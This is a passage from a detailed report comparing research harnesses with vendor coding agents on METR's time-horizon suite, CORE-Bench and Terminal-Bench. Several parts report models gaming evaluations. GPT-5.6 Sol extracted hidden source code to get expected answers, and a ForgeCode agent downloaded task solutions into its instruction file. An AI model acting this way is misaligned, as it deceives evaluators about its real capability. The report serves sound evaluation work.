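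Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon instead rose from 122 minutes to 164, though METR did not list the model's task scores among the significant differences. On the newer suite, the gaps nearly disappeared, with o3 at 116 minutes in Vivaria and 119 in Inspect. A paired test on the February runs would be a better check for a modest harness effect than the bootstrap shares.

### Products with nobody to talk to

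Jurkovic also saw mistakes in the products' transcripts. GPT-5 in Codex often ended its run with a short report to a nonexistent user, with offers such as "If you want, I can also commit these changes to git." He suspects that the model did not recognise that the setting was fully automated, and that the lack of user replies may have pushed it into situations unlike its training.

Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes stuck to a plan for too long. In one run it wrote a four-step plan, found at the fourth step that its solution was not very good, and submitted it anyway. Jurkovic wonders whether the model is reluctant to un-tick completed items. Claude Code's instructions to keep a to-do list may encourage this, though he did not test this by removing them.

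In another task, the agent could query a function only a limited number of times. In several runs, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code used up most of its queries in an automated script that didn't print the results, and so learned nothing from them.

METR reports these mistakes as impressions, without counts, so we can't tell how much they hurt either product's performance. They do fit METR's explanation of why the products gained so little, which is that people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively and check the work as it goes, while an agent on METR's tasks gets no human input. METR adds that its tasks probably differ somewhat from what customers ask for.

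A user could have told Opus 4.5 to abandon its plan and try something else. The February scores are therefore a lower bound for unattended use, and someone misusing the product might get more out of it by supervising it.

### Limits of the comparison

Claude Code and Codex might need more tokens than METR's harnesses. To check, Jurkovic plotted each agent's score against tokens used, counting every attempt still unfinished at that point as a failure. A curve that flattens suggests a larger budget would not help. A sudden rise at the end suggests the agent was running out of tokens and submitted whatever it had. The curve for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code had not clearly flattened, so he repeated the measurement with 32 million tokens, four times the original budget. The preliminary horizon barely changed, so he concluded that the budget was probably not a big factor.

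The choice of model may have lowered Codex's result. OpenAI also offered GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 tuned for coding agents, and METR thinks it could be much better at using Codex. Jurkovic chose plain GPT-5 to compare Codex more directly with Triframe. He doubts that the tuned version would have more than doubled the horizon.

Even a twofold error would be large for a claim that a model can't do something. In January METR estimated that frontier models' time horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024, so a harness that halves a model's horizon would make the model look three or four months less advanced than it is.

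METR also calls its wrappers "rough around the edges". It expects that small changes, such as a prompt urging the agent not to give up early, could make the products moderately better. API timeouts also caused minor problems, but METR does not believe they had a large effect.

Some of the Inspect SWE fixes listed in the previous section, including those for truncated replies and lost history, came after METR's runs. Jurkovic could have caught such faults by reading transcripts when they made a product fail a task by a wide margin, but he could have missed them when the product failed narrowly.

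Another limit is that METR compared each product with only one of its own harnesses, the one that seemed to suit the model better. Preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe. This is the right comparison for METR, whose guidelines tell evaluators to use their best harness, but it is less reassuring for an evaluator who has only a ReAct loop and wants to test GPT-5.

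Choosing the better of two noisy results also gives METR's side a slight advantage, since the higher result is probably due partly to luck. METR's usual procedure reduces this problem. METR says its staff pick the harness for a new model on a small development set, with Claude Code and Codex among the candidates, and then measure the horizon on a separate, larger set of tasks.

### Earlier trials

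METR had previously tested Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 3.7 in April 2025 and later with Claude Opus 4, and had not seen major improvements over its own harnesses.

The trial with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, in November 2025, produced a much larger gap, in favour of METR's main harness. The model's horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes in that harness and, by a preliminary estimate, under an hour in Codex. METR also tried a simple harness with automatic compaction, which seemed to do worse than the main one too. METR suspects that Codex suits slightly different workflows from those METR's tasks require, and says that the compaction harness had gone through far fewer rounds of improvement.

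This trial bears on the worry about GPT-5-Codex because OpenAI built the model for its own coding product, and the product still did worse. But the evidence is weak. For infrastructure reasons, METR could not run the harnesses on exactly the same tasks, and it says the comparison was not perfectly like-for-like. A faulty setup could also explain why the product cut the model's time horizon by more than half.

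### Objections on LessWrong

In April 2026, *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticised METR for not testing Claude Code or Codex. The post argued that much of the practical progress in coding agents during 2025 had come from harnesses, so METR's chart had understated what the best systems could do since the two products came out. It called METR's harness "almost certainly worse". It also mistook Inspect, the framework in which METR runs several harnesses, for the harness itself. The writers added a correction after a commenter pointed them to the February note.

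One commenter in the thread asked why METR's tasks should be so insensitive to the choice of harness when Terminal-Bench and Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, both find large differences between harnesses. A METR employee confirmed that METR had tested the products, along with other harnesses from the research literature. He defended the chart, saying that its wide intervals mostly reflect uncertainty about the task suite, so differences between models are generally still significant. He agreed that the shortage of long tasks was a real problem.

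That shortage may be part of the answer to the commenter's question. By the post's count, 82 of the 228 tasks take a person less than four minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved them 98% of the time, so they are too easy to separate a good harness from a mediocre one. Only 31 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR has timed people on just five of those. Insensitive tasks probably don't fully explain why benchmarks differ, though, because Claude Code did far better than a research harness on CORE-Bench, which uses a different kind of task.

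### Later models

In February METR expected to keep measuring the difference as new models came out. As of 22 November 2026, its list of notes included no repeat of the comparison, although a new one could also appear in a report on a single model, as the one for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did.

When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI supplied a guide for outside assessors on setting up the Codex harness. METR reported results from ReAct, without a paired run in Codex. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in ReAct, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimated time horizon is about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success.

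METR believes that a harness's prompts can affect how often a model cheats. If a model does cheat, a paired run could therefore show a large gap between harnesses that comes mostly from cheating rather than elicitation. The evaluator would have to apply the same cheating checks to both harnesses and report the cheating rate for each.

The 228-task suite is also nearing the limit of what it can measure. Since May 2026, METR has warned that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable on it. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), uses harder tasks. It adds tasks that would take people far longer and more open-ended ones, such as designing new AI evaluations, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks give a harness more chances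 to lose track of earlier work, so similar results from ReAct and Claude Code on the old suite are weak evidence that they would perform similarly on the new one.

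## CORE-Bench in a research scaffold and in Claude Code

Ten weeks before METR's note, a team at Princeton had reported a different result. On CORE-Bench, a benchmark of scientific reproduction, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 42% of the tasks in the team's own harness and 78% in Claude Code. After the team corrected some of its grading, the Claude Code score rose to 95%. In June 2026 several of the same researchers published a corrected benchmark. On that version the gap for Opus 4.5 shrank to 8 percentage points, but a newer OpenAI model scored 44 points higher in OpenAI's own product than in the Princeton harness.

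### Reproducing a published result

*CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) tests whether an agent can reproduce a scientific paper's results using the paper's code and data. Its 90 papers, in computer science, social science and medicine, come from CodeOcean, a site where researchers publish code in a form others can run. For each paper, the agent must answer questions about the output, such as a neural network's accuracy at a certain point in training or a correlation shown in a plot. The agent passes only if it answers all of a paper's questions correctly.

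CORE-Bench Hard, the hardest of the three levels, has 45 test tasks. The agent receives the code, the data and a README file. It has to install the right software, work out which command to run, run it and find the answers in the output.

To grade the answers, Siegel and colleagues ran each paper's code three times and calculated a 95% prediction interval, the range in which the result of another run should fall. Only 17 of the 181 questions have answers that vary from run to run. For the rest, the interval is a single value, so the grader could reject a correct number over a difference in rounding.

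The same researchers built CORE-Agent by adapting AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent. They reviewed AutoGPT's failures on a separate set of papers, then added a check that the agent had submitted its answer file in the right format. They also added hints to the prompt, such as to install all required packages before running code and to look for images in the results folder. The work took a few days and raised GPT-4o's score on CORE-Bench Hard from 6.7% to 21.5%. Siegel and colleagues expected stronger models to need less of this help.

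CORE-Agent later became the standard harness for CORE-Bench on Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL). Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues built HAL, described in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), because researchers rarely ran different models in the same harness. Of the nine benchmarks they chose, only two had earlier results for four or more of their models in one harness. HAL's version of CORE-Agent uses smolagents, an open-source Hugging Face library that makes it easy to swap models. Every model runs in the same harness, but CORE-Agent's designers had tuned it to CORE-Bench, so an evaluator had good reason to expect it to do well there.

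### From 42% to 78% to 95%

In late November 2025, HAL published a CORE-Bench score of 42% for Opus 4.5 in the CORE-Agent scaffold. Nicholas Carlini then submitted a run of the same model in Claude Code. On 3 December, Kapoor (2025), in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, announced that HAL had spent three days validating Carlini's results and now considered the benchmark solved. The validation matters because Carlini is a researcher at Anthropic, which makes both Opus 4.5 and Claude Code.

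| Opus 4.5 run | Tasks solved | Score | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent, automatic grading | 19 of 45 | 42.2% | |
| Claude Code, automatic grading | 35 of 45 | 77.8% | Harness |
| Claude Code, manual corrections | 42 of 44 | 95.5% | Grading, and one task removed |

The harness accounts for the first 36 points and the corrections for the other 18. HAL ran each harness once, but the 16-task gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Claude Code failed ten tasks, so CORE-Agent can have solved at most ten that Claude Code did not. Even if it solved all ten, Claude Code would have solved 26 that CORE-Agent failed, and the exact McNemar test gives p = 0.011.

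The corrections concerned nine tasks. On eight of them, HAL's team checked Opus 4.5's answers by hand and accepted them. The original grader had penalised tiny numerical differences, and some questions were vague enough to have more than one valid answer. The team removed the ninth task because it needed a dataset from a web address that no longer works. (Adding eight passes to 35 would make 43, so either one of the eight had already passed or the removed task had.)

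HAL regraded only the Claude Code run. Its leaderboard page, *CORE-Bench Hard*, shows a manually validated score for that run alone and still lists CORE-Agent at 42.2%. Comparing CORE-Agent's 42% with Claude Code's 95% therefore mixes two grading standards. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes this comparison when it attributes the whole jump to fixing bugs and using "a less constrained scaffold". If Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent had also given good answers to all eight misgraded tasks, it would have solved at most 27 of 44, or 61%, which is still 34 points behind Claude Code.

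Grading errors like these tend to hide a harness effect, since only an agent that finds the right answer can have it wrongly rejected. Anthropic gives the example of a grader that rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". When Siegel and colleagues built the benchmark, the best agent solved about 20% of the tasks and seldom got far enough for such errors to matter. Kapoor estimates that automatic grading was adequate up to a score of about 80%, and Claude Code's 78% was close to that limit. An evaluator who finds that a product and a research harness have both stalled at a similar score should check whether grading errors are limiting them.

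### Earlier Claude models

Carlini also submitted Claude Code runs for three older models. The table compares them with the CORE-Agent scores that Kapoor used. All runs were graded automatically on the original 45 tasks.

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Claude Code's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 33.3% | 46.7% | 6 tasks |
| Opus 4.1 | 51.1% | 42.2% | −4 tasks |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44.4% | 62.2% | 8 tasks |
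| Opus 4.5 | 42.2% | 77.8% | 16 tasks |

The smaller gaps are much less certain. With Opus 4.1, CORE-Agent solved four more tasks than Claude Code, a difference too small to be significant regardless of which tasks each solved. Sonnet 4's gap is significant only if CORE-Agent solved no task that Claude Code failed, and Sonnet 4.5's only if CORE-Agent solved at most two such tasks.

The Opus 4.1 result is also weaker because it depends on the reasoning setting. HAL ran many models both with and without a "high" reasoning budget of 4,096 tokens, and CORE-Agent's 51.1% comes from a run without it. With high reasoning, Opus 4.1 scored at most 42.2% in either of HAL's research harnesses, which equals its Claude Code score. The figures for the two Sonnet models come from the high setting. With Opus 4.5, CORE-Agent scored 42.2% at both settings, according to HAL's results pages *Claude Opus 4.5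 (November 2025)* and *Claude Opus 4.5 High (November 2025)*.

Claude Code outperformed CORE-Agent at a lower estimated cost. HAL's estimates, which ignore discounts for reused text, put the cost of running Opus 4.5 at $87 in Claude Code and $169 in CORE-Agent. Claude Code was also cheaper for the other three models.

METR's advice to use the best available harness would not have helped a HAL evaluator here. HAL also has a generalist agent meant for many benchmarks, but Opus 4.5 solved only 33% of the tasks with it, or 31% with high reasoning. An earlier paired run would not have helped either. An evaluator who compared CORE-Agent with Claude Code using Opus 4.1 would have concluded that CORE-Agent was good enough, but that was no longer true with Opus 4.5.

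### The corrected benchmark

In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) searched the logs of strong agents for flaws in the 45 tasks. They found 15 tasks with errors, including the kinds that Carlini had reported. They also found 20 tasks, including four of those 15, where an agent could get the answer without reproducing the paper. In one task, the agent could guess the label of a blue line from the order in which a common plotting library assigns colours.

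The team removed 16 tasks, edited 15 and added ten, leaving 39 in CORE-Bench v1.1. The new grader accepts unrounded answers and, on a few questions, more than one answer. The team then ran three models in CORE-Agent, in their developers' products and in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. The brackets show 95% Wilson intervals, which are confidence intervals that work well for scores close to 100%.

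| Model | CORE-Agent | Developer's product | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% (36.2–66.1) | 94.9% in Codex CLI (83.1–98.6) | 84.6% (70.3–92.8) |
| Opus 4.5 | 82.1% (67.3–91.0) | 89.7% in Claude Code (76.4–95.9) | 82.1% (67.3–91.0) |
| Opus 4.6 | 100% (91.0–100) | 92.3% in Claude Code (79.7–97.3) | 82.1% (67.3–91.0) |

GPT-5.4 ran at medium reasoning effort in both CORE-Agent and Codex. In Codex, it solved 17 of the 19 tasks it had failed in CORE-Agent and all the tasks it had passed there. The exact McNemar test on this 17-to-0 split gives p = 0.000015, the strongest evidence of a harness effect on either version of the benchmark.

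The gaps for the two Claude models could easily be due to chance. Opus 4.6 passed every task in CORE-Agent and failed three in Claude Code, which gives p = 0.25. Opus 4.5 solved three more tasks in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent, and p is at least 0.25 there too.

The settings for the Claude pairs also differed. Both models ran with extended reasoning in Claude Code but not in CORE-Agent, which probably favoured Claude Code. The time limits favoured CORE-Agent, which had five hours per task to the products' 45 minutes. The products could retry up to three times and CORE-Agent only once. Five of Claude Code's seven failures across the two Opus models were timeouts. In one of them, Opus 4.6 had diagnosed a bug in the paper's code and computed the right answer, but time ran out before the harness collected it. Opus 4.6's perfect score in CORE-Agent therefore doesn't show that CORE-Agent is stronger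 than Claude Code, which might have matched the score with more time.

Changing the product version could move the floor by more than most of these gaps. GPT-5.1 scored about 40% higher in Codex CLI 0.122 than in 0.130.0. In the newer version, it ran about two-thirds as many commands and wrote a quarter as many output tokens. The Codex scores in the table come from the older, higher-scoring version. An evaluator who had installed the newer one could have set a much lower floor for GPT-5.1.

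### How the harnesses failed

Nadgir and colleagues sorted the 56 failures by cause, using a language model to read the logs. The counts cover three runs each for CORE-Agent and OpenCode but two each for Claude Code and Codex, so the totals are not directly comparable across columns.

| Cause of failure | Claude Code | Codex CLI | OpenCode | CORE-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong metric or computation | 2 | 2 | 0 | 14 |
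| Timeout after repeated failed fixes | 3 | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| Gave up without an answer | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Could not install required software | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Fell back on reading an image or searching the web | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Precision or rounding | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Timeout from a slow process | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong answer format | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 7 | 3 | 20 | 26 |

Most OpenCode failures happened while the agent was still trying to get the code working. CORE-Agent's failures were more often wrong answers. GPT-5.4 accounts for 19 of CORE-Agent's 26 failures.

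The researchers trace much of CORE-Agent's deficit to how models found their answers in it. Many answers appear both in a figure and in the text that the code prints. Opus 4.5 read the answer off a figure in 3% of runs in Claude Code and 62% in CORE-Agent, while GPT-5.4 did so in 1% of runs in Codex and 56% in CORE-Agent. Reading a figure worked 93% of the time if the paper's code had run properly, but only 47% of the time if the agent had first abandoned the original code. The researchers attribute most of CORE-Agent's gap to these failures.

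Models also rewrote the paper's code more often in CORE-Agent. Agents that found the cause of a fault and repaired it succeeded in 95% of cases, against 68% for agents that wrote a replacement from scratch. GPT-5.4 and the two Claude models repaired the code 49% of the time in CORE-Agent, compared with 82% in Codex. Hard tasks could both push agents into rewriting and make them fail, which would exaggerate the difference in success rates. The success rates were almost the same on the 26 tasks where the researchers saw both approaches, though each task had only a few runs.

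Individual logs point to faults in the set-up. One task asks for the study group with the highest median on a measure of heart shape. GPT-5.4 in CORE-Agent stopped after eight messages because the format of its output ended the run before the analysis started. In Codex, it spent 56 messages working around file restrictions and got the answer. In another task, the links to the data pointed to a folder that did not exist. GPT-5.4 searched the web for the paper's published figure and submitted one from the wrong experiment, whereas Opus 4.6, also in CORE-Agent, replaced the broken links and solved the task. METR's guidelines would class a broken link or a premature stop as a spurious failure. Opus 4.6's 100% shows that a harness can have such faults and still produce a perfect score, because the model may repair them itself.

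In CORE-Agent, GPT-5.4 also did not work longer on the tasks it failed, averaging about 36 messages on those and 37 on the tasks it passed. In Codex, it used about 75 messages on the tasks it solved there but not in CORE-Agent, close to the 70 it used on tasks it solved in both. Nadgir and colleagues take this as a sign that CORE-Agent's constraints stopped the model more than the difficulty of the tasks did.

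Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but the two harnesses gave different results on 12 of the 39 tasks. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 each solved every task in at least one of the three harnesses. Some of this variation is chance, because the score in each harness comes from a single run. Still, an evaluator using only CORE-Agent would have underestimated what GPT-5.4 could do by about half.

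### Why CORE-Agent's score for Opus 4.5 doubled

Opus 4.5 scored 42.2% in CORE-Agent in November 2025 and 82.1% on the corrected benchmark in 2026. The reasoning setting can't explain the rise, because the model scored the same with and without extended reasoning in 2025 and ran without it in 2026.

The tasks and the grading also changed. The corrected benchmark keeps 29 of the original 45 tasks and adds ten new ones. Opus 4.5 solved 32 of these 39, so it must have solved at least 22 of the 29 original tasks, even if it solved all ten new ones. In 2025 it had solved only 19 of the 45. At least three tasks therefore went from fail to pass, and probably more did, because many of the removed tasks had shortcuts and should have been among the easier ones. The looser grading would turn some failures into passes, and a second run would change other results by chance.

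CORE-Agent may also have changed. Nadgir and colleagues do not say whether they altered its code, and they did not regrade the 2025 run, so it is unclear how much of the 40-point rise came from a fairer benchmark and how much from a better harness. The 36-point gap of December 2025 is a real difference between two runs, but a poor guide to how much a research harness usually misses. GPT-5.4's 44-point gap is better evidence because it comes from the corrected tasks with the same grader and reasoning effort, although the time limits differed.

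### Two explanations from 2025

Kapoor offered two possible reasons for Claude Code's lead with Opus 4.5 and was unsure of both. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code. Or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, may have started to hinder stronger ones.

The tuning explanation fits the December pattern, in which Claude Code's lead was largest with the two 4.5 models, but it fits Opus 4.6 badly. If Anthropic's models had become more and more dependent on Claude Code, this later model should have struggled in CORE-Agent, but it solved every task there. GPT-5.4's results do not support the explanation either. The model scored 84.6% in OpenCode, which OpenAI does not make, so most of the 44-point gap looks like a weakness of CORE-Agent with this model. OpenCode ran it at high effort, but in Codex raising the effort from medium to high gained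 only one task. Training on a single harness could still matter, and swapping models between two vendors' harnesses, as others have done on Terminal-Bench, tests this more directly.

The logs give some support to the second explanation. To fix errors that GPT-4o made in 2024, Siegel and colleagues gave CORE-Agent a tool for asking a vision model about images, along with hints on finding figures and converting documents into pictures. Two years later, much stronger models read answers off figures at least ten times as often in CORE-Agent as in the products, and often misread them. But HAL had by then rebuilt CORE-Agent with a different library, and some of the hints may have been lost. Opus 4.6 also counts against this explanation, since it solved all 39 tasks despite the instructions.

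Neither the 2025 post nor the 2026 paper reports the obvious experiment of deleting the hints from CORE-Agent and running the same models again. On present evidence, specific faults in CORE-Agent that some models get around and others don't explain the results better than either of Kapoor's suggestions. Old instructions may be among those faults.

HAL's designers had assumed that models and harnesses were only loosely connected, so one harness would work for every model. After Carlini's submission, Kapoor wrote that this assumption might no longer hold and that the HAL team was considering harnesses suited to particular models. He also asked AI companies to name the harness whenever they publish a score.

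## Terminal-Bench with a neutral harness and with vendors' agents

The Terminal-Bench team built a neutral harness and has run the same models in it and in their developers' products. On version 2.1 of the benchmark, models from Anthropic and OpenAI scored about 3 to 5 points higher in the products. Other comparisons on Terminal-Bench tasks had very different results. In one, a model lost 37 points when researchers moved it to another company's harness, and in another the shipped product came last of ten.

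### The tasks and the neutral agent

Terminal-Bench is a joint project of Stanford University and the Laude Institute. Version 2.0 has 89 tasks, which the designers chose so that the best models of the time would score below 50%. According to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, each task comes with a human-written solution, which shows that the task is possible, and with tests that check the container's state after the agent finishes. The agent can use any method to reach the required state.

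Merrill and Shaw released Terminus, the neutral agent, in May 2025, partly because agent products often do not run fully unattended. They may ask for approval, and some can run only pre-approved commands or cannot open a second shell. Terminus never asks the user anything, and its only tool is the terminal. To edit a file, it types a command or opens a text editor such as vim. Merrill and Shaw also suspected that companies like OpenAI had designed their agents around the strengths and limits of their own models, so they did not design Terminus for any particular model.

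According to Terminal-Bench, the neutral harness Terminus ranked second on the benchmark at its release, behind Claude Code, a vendor's product.

Two of the original complaints are now weaker. Harbor and Inspect now run products in unattended modes, and the Terminal-Bench leaderboard lists a Chinese model, GLM 5.1, running in Claude Code.

### The reproducibility objection

*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to keep products out of a benchmark. Products differ in their tools and retry policies and change from release to release, so a score from a product depends on the vendor's engineering as well as the model, and nobody can reproduce it after the product updates. Claw-Eval has 300 tasks, ranging from scheduling to video editing, and tested 14 models in one harness, with no prompt or retry rule written for any particular model.

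This objection is strong when the aim is to rank models. The drop in GPT-5.1's CORE-Bench score between two versions of Codex shows how much an update can matter. Using one fixed version solves part of the problem, as long as the vendor keeps that version available and working. But a test of whether a model is unable to do something should include the vendor's engineering, and the evaluator can repeat the comparison when the product changes.

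Ye and colleagues also checked whether their harness favoured Claude models, since they had drawn on Claude Code when designing it. They counted the tool calls that the harness rejected as malformed. It rejected 1.5% of calls from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 2.1% from Claude Opus 4.6, and several models from other companies had lower rates. This is decent evidence that the harness treats the models evenly. It does not show whether the models would do better elsewhere, because a harness can hold every model back by a similar amount, and Ye and colleagues ran none of their tasks in a product.

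### Six pairs on the version 2.1 leaderboard

The table shows the six models that had entries with both their developer's product and Terminus 2 on Terminal-Bench's leaderboard in mid-2026. A member of the Terminal-Bench team ran every entry. Gemini CLI is Google's coding agent.

| Model | Developer's product | Terminus 2 | Product's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.4% ± 2.2 (Codex CLI) | 78.2% ± 2.4 | 5.2 |
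| Claude Fable 5 | 83.1% ± 2.0 (Claude Code) | 80.4% ± 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% ± 2.5 (Claude Code) | 74.6% ± 2.4 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.7% ± 2.7 (Claude Code) | 66.1% ± 2.7 | 3.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.7% ± 2.9 (Gemini CLI) | 70.3% ± 2.9 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.3% ± 2.7 (Gemini CLI) | 74.4% ± 2.6 | −8.1 |

The leaderboard does not define its error bars, so it is unclear how many of these gaps are real. If the bars are 95% intervals, the gaps for GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3 Pro are statistically significant, and those for Fable 5 and Opus 4.7 fall just short. If they are single standard errors, only the Gemini 3 Pro gap is significant. Results for each task would allow a more sensitive paired test.

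In all four Anthropic and OpenAI pairs, the model scored higher with the vendor's agent, so Terminus 2 probably understates what these models can do by a few points. For GPT-5.5 the gap is slightly more than the 5-point margin used as an example earlier. Gemini 3 Pro's result is harder to interpret because it beat its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, by 4 points in Terminus 2, which suggests that something may have gone wrong in one of the runs.

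Some of the lead may also come from settings. According to Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* page, some agents fix the model's reasoning effort or adjust it during a run, in ways an evaluator cannot see or correct. Fable 5's scores may include some answers from the older Opus 4.8, which takes over when Anthropic's safety filters flag a request.

Scores from different organisations can't reliably extend the table to newer models, because a difference in infrastructure alone can move a Terminal-Bench score by more than any of the Anthropic or OpenAI gaps in the table. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, a later copy of the leaderboard, lists GPT-6 Astra at 87.4% in Codex CLI. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), from a company that runs its own benchmark tests, lists the same model at 87.27% in Terminus 2. The two scores come from different infrastructure, so they don't establish that the gap has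 closed.

*Benchmarks as Software*, the audit behind version 2.1, reports a much larger harness effect. Switching from Codex to Terminus 2 with the same OpenAI model lowered accuracy by up to 29.9 points. The gap closed when the auditors gave each task a larger budget, and they concluded that the Terminus 2 runs had lacked time rather than ability. Terminal-Bench sets a time limit for every task, so an agent that works slowly in a given harness fails tasks it could have finished. An evaluator who finds a gap like this should raise the time limit before concluding that the model can't do the tasks.

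### Where the shipped agent came last

Claude Opus 4.6 gave the opposite result on version 2.0. Vaughan's *Harness Performance on Terminal-Bench* cites the official leaderboard for scores of 58.0% in Claude Code and 74.7% in Terminus-KIRA, a harness derived from Terminus 2. Wizwand's *Agentic Coding on TerminalBench 2* gives the same two figures and ranks Claude Code last of ten harnesses running an Opus model. The ordinary Terminus 2 scored 62.9%, and the top entry, the open-source coding agent ForgeCode, scored 81.8%. Both pages report results from tests run by others.

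Faults in the benchmark explain some of Claude Code's poor showing. Terminal-Bench (2026) found that Claude Code with Opus 4.6 gained 12.1 points, more than any other pairing of harness and model it tested, after the team repaired 28 of the 89 tasks for version 2.1. That would raise its score to about 70%. One faulty task asked for a PostgreSQL query, but its tests expected Spark SQL, a different database language. Eight other tasks gave the container too few resources for at least one valid approach. Claude Code uses some of the container's memory, so these tasks may have hurt it more than harnesses that run outside the container. The repairs would probably have helped Terminus-KIRA too, so it is unclear how much of the 16.7-point gap would remain.

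Better engineering probably also explains some of the gap. Vaughan describes several of the methods behind the higher scores. Meta-Harness, a Stanford system that searches automatically for better harness designs, scored 76.4%. It gives the model a summary of the container's files, programming languages and package managers at the start, which saves two to five turns of exploration. ForgeCode makes the agent review its work before submitting it, and rearranges its tool descriptions to reduce malformed calls.

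None of this requires access to the model's internals, so a capable attacker could do the same. If a public harness fairly beats the vendor's product, an evaluator should treat the higher score as a lower bound on the model's capability, unless the lead comes from tuning to the 89 public tasks.

### Answers hidden in submitted harnesses

An unusually high score also needs checking for cheating. Terminal-Bench's undated notice, *Leaderboard integrity update*, describes three harnesses whose version 2.0 results the team could not accept as they stood.

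- OB-1, from a company called OpenBlock, had encrypted task solutions stored inside its program file. Terminal-Bench removed it from the leaderboard, and OpenBlock apologised publicly. OpenBlock had also changed the time limits in an earlier submission to version 1.0.
- Pilot, from QuantFlow, uploaded each task's folder of tests when it set up its agent. QuantFlow called this an accident. Terminal-Bench removed the entry and invited the company to resubmit.
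- ForgeCode begins each task by writing a file of standing instructions for the model. In several attempts its agent downloaded the solution from the internet and put it in that file. Terminal-Bench changed those attempts to failures.

Downloaded answers may account for little of ForgeCode's lead over Claude Code. Codesota's *ForgeCode / Claude Opus 4.6*, another results page, lists ForgeCode at 79.8% in late April 2026, 2 points below its March score. If the rescoring caused the drop, the downloaded answers explain about 2 points of the original 24-point lead.

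Terminal-Bench now requires full logs for every successful attempt and has an AI agent review them. Evaluators need the same check when they use a public leaderboard score as a lower bound on a model's capability. If the harness behind that score contains the answers, the bound will be too high, and an evaluation harness without the answers will appear to miss capability that the model does not have.

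### Harder versions, run only in products

The team published its first results for version 3.0 entirely from product agents. This version has 74 harder tasks, and Terminal-Bench reports these scores:

| Product agent | Models and their scores |
|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol 34.4%, GPT-5.6 Terra 20.8%, GPT-5.6 Luna 14.3% |
| Claude Code | Claude Fable 5 33.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 21.1%, Claude Sonnet 5 14.6%, GLM 5.2 5.1% |
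| Cursor CLI | Grok 4.5 17.8% |

This version of Terminal-Bench allows internet access on the grounds that agents show their abilities best with their full set of tools. This differs sharply from the 2025 view that products were poor scientific instruments. Terminal-Bench's first set of science tasks also used products, and Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code scored highest at 30.0%.

These results include no Terminus scores for version 3.0, so they don't show whether the neutral harness falls further behind on harder tasks. It might, because Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 were 4.9 points apart on version 2.1 and 12.7 points apart on version 3.0, which suggests that the older tasks compress differences between models, and perhaps between harnesses too. Version 3.0 also runs its tests in a separate container from the agent, which makes them harder for an agent to tamper with.

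### Two models, two vendors' harnesses

If developers train their models to work in their own products, a model should do worse in a rival's. Kapoor suggested such tuning as one reason for Claude Code's lead on CORE-Bench. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about security, and its benchmark, Boundary-Bench, measures how much worse agents do when an organisation restricts their network access, files and privileges. The team also wanted to know whether the cost of a run depended on the model or the harness, so they ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and xAI's Grok 4.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in both Codex and xAI's coding agent, Grok Build.

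The table gives the results without any restrictions. Each score covers three attempts at all 89 tasks at high reasoning effort, and the cost is the average for one pass through the benchmark.

| Harness | GPT-5.6 Luna | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 71.9% ($13.28) | 76.8% ($61.69) |
| Grok Build | 34.5% ($12.85) | 82.0% ($46.20) |

Luna's success rate fell by more than half in Grok Build, a drop far too large to be chance over 267 attempts. Grok 4.5 scored 5.2 points lower in Codex, which alone could be chance. But it also did worse in Codex under both restricted conditions, by 7.5 and 12 points, so the difference is probably real.

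Each model did best in its own developer's harness, as the tuning explanation predicts. The sizes of the differences fit that explanation less well, because Grok 4.5 did far better in Codex than Luna did in Grok Build. A simpler possibility is that some part of Grok Build, such as its tool-call format, does not work properly with OpenAI's models. Davidovich and colleagues do not say why Luna failed, and they caution that changing the harness changes the prompt, tools and interface together. The Codex results look sound, since Terminal-Bench's own run of Luna in Codex scored 75.7%.

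Grok Build produced the highest score in the table with Grok 4.5 (82%) and the lowest with Luna. An evaluator who picked it for the first result and then used it to test Luna would have reported less than half of Luna's ability. The lower bound on that ability therefore has to come from OpenAI's product.

### Controlled studies with small effects

Two controlled studies from 2026 found that the harness usually matters little to the score and sometimes matters a great deal to the cost.

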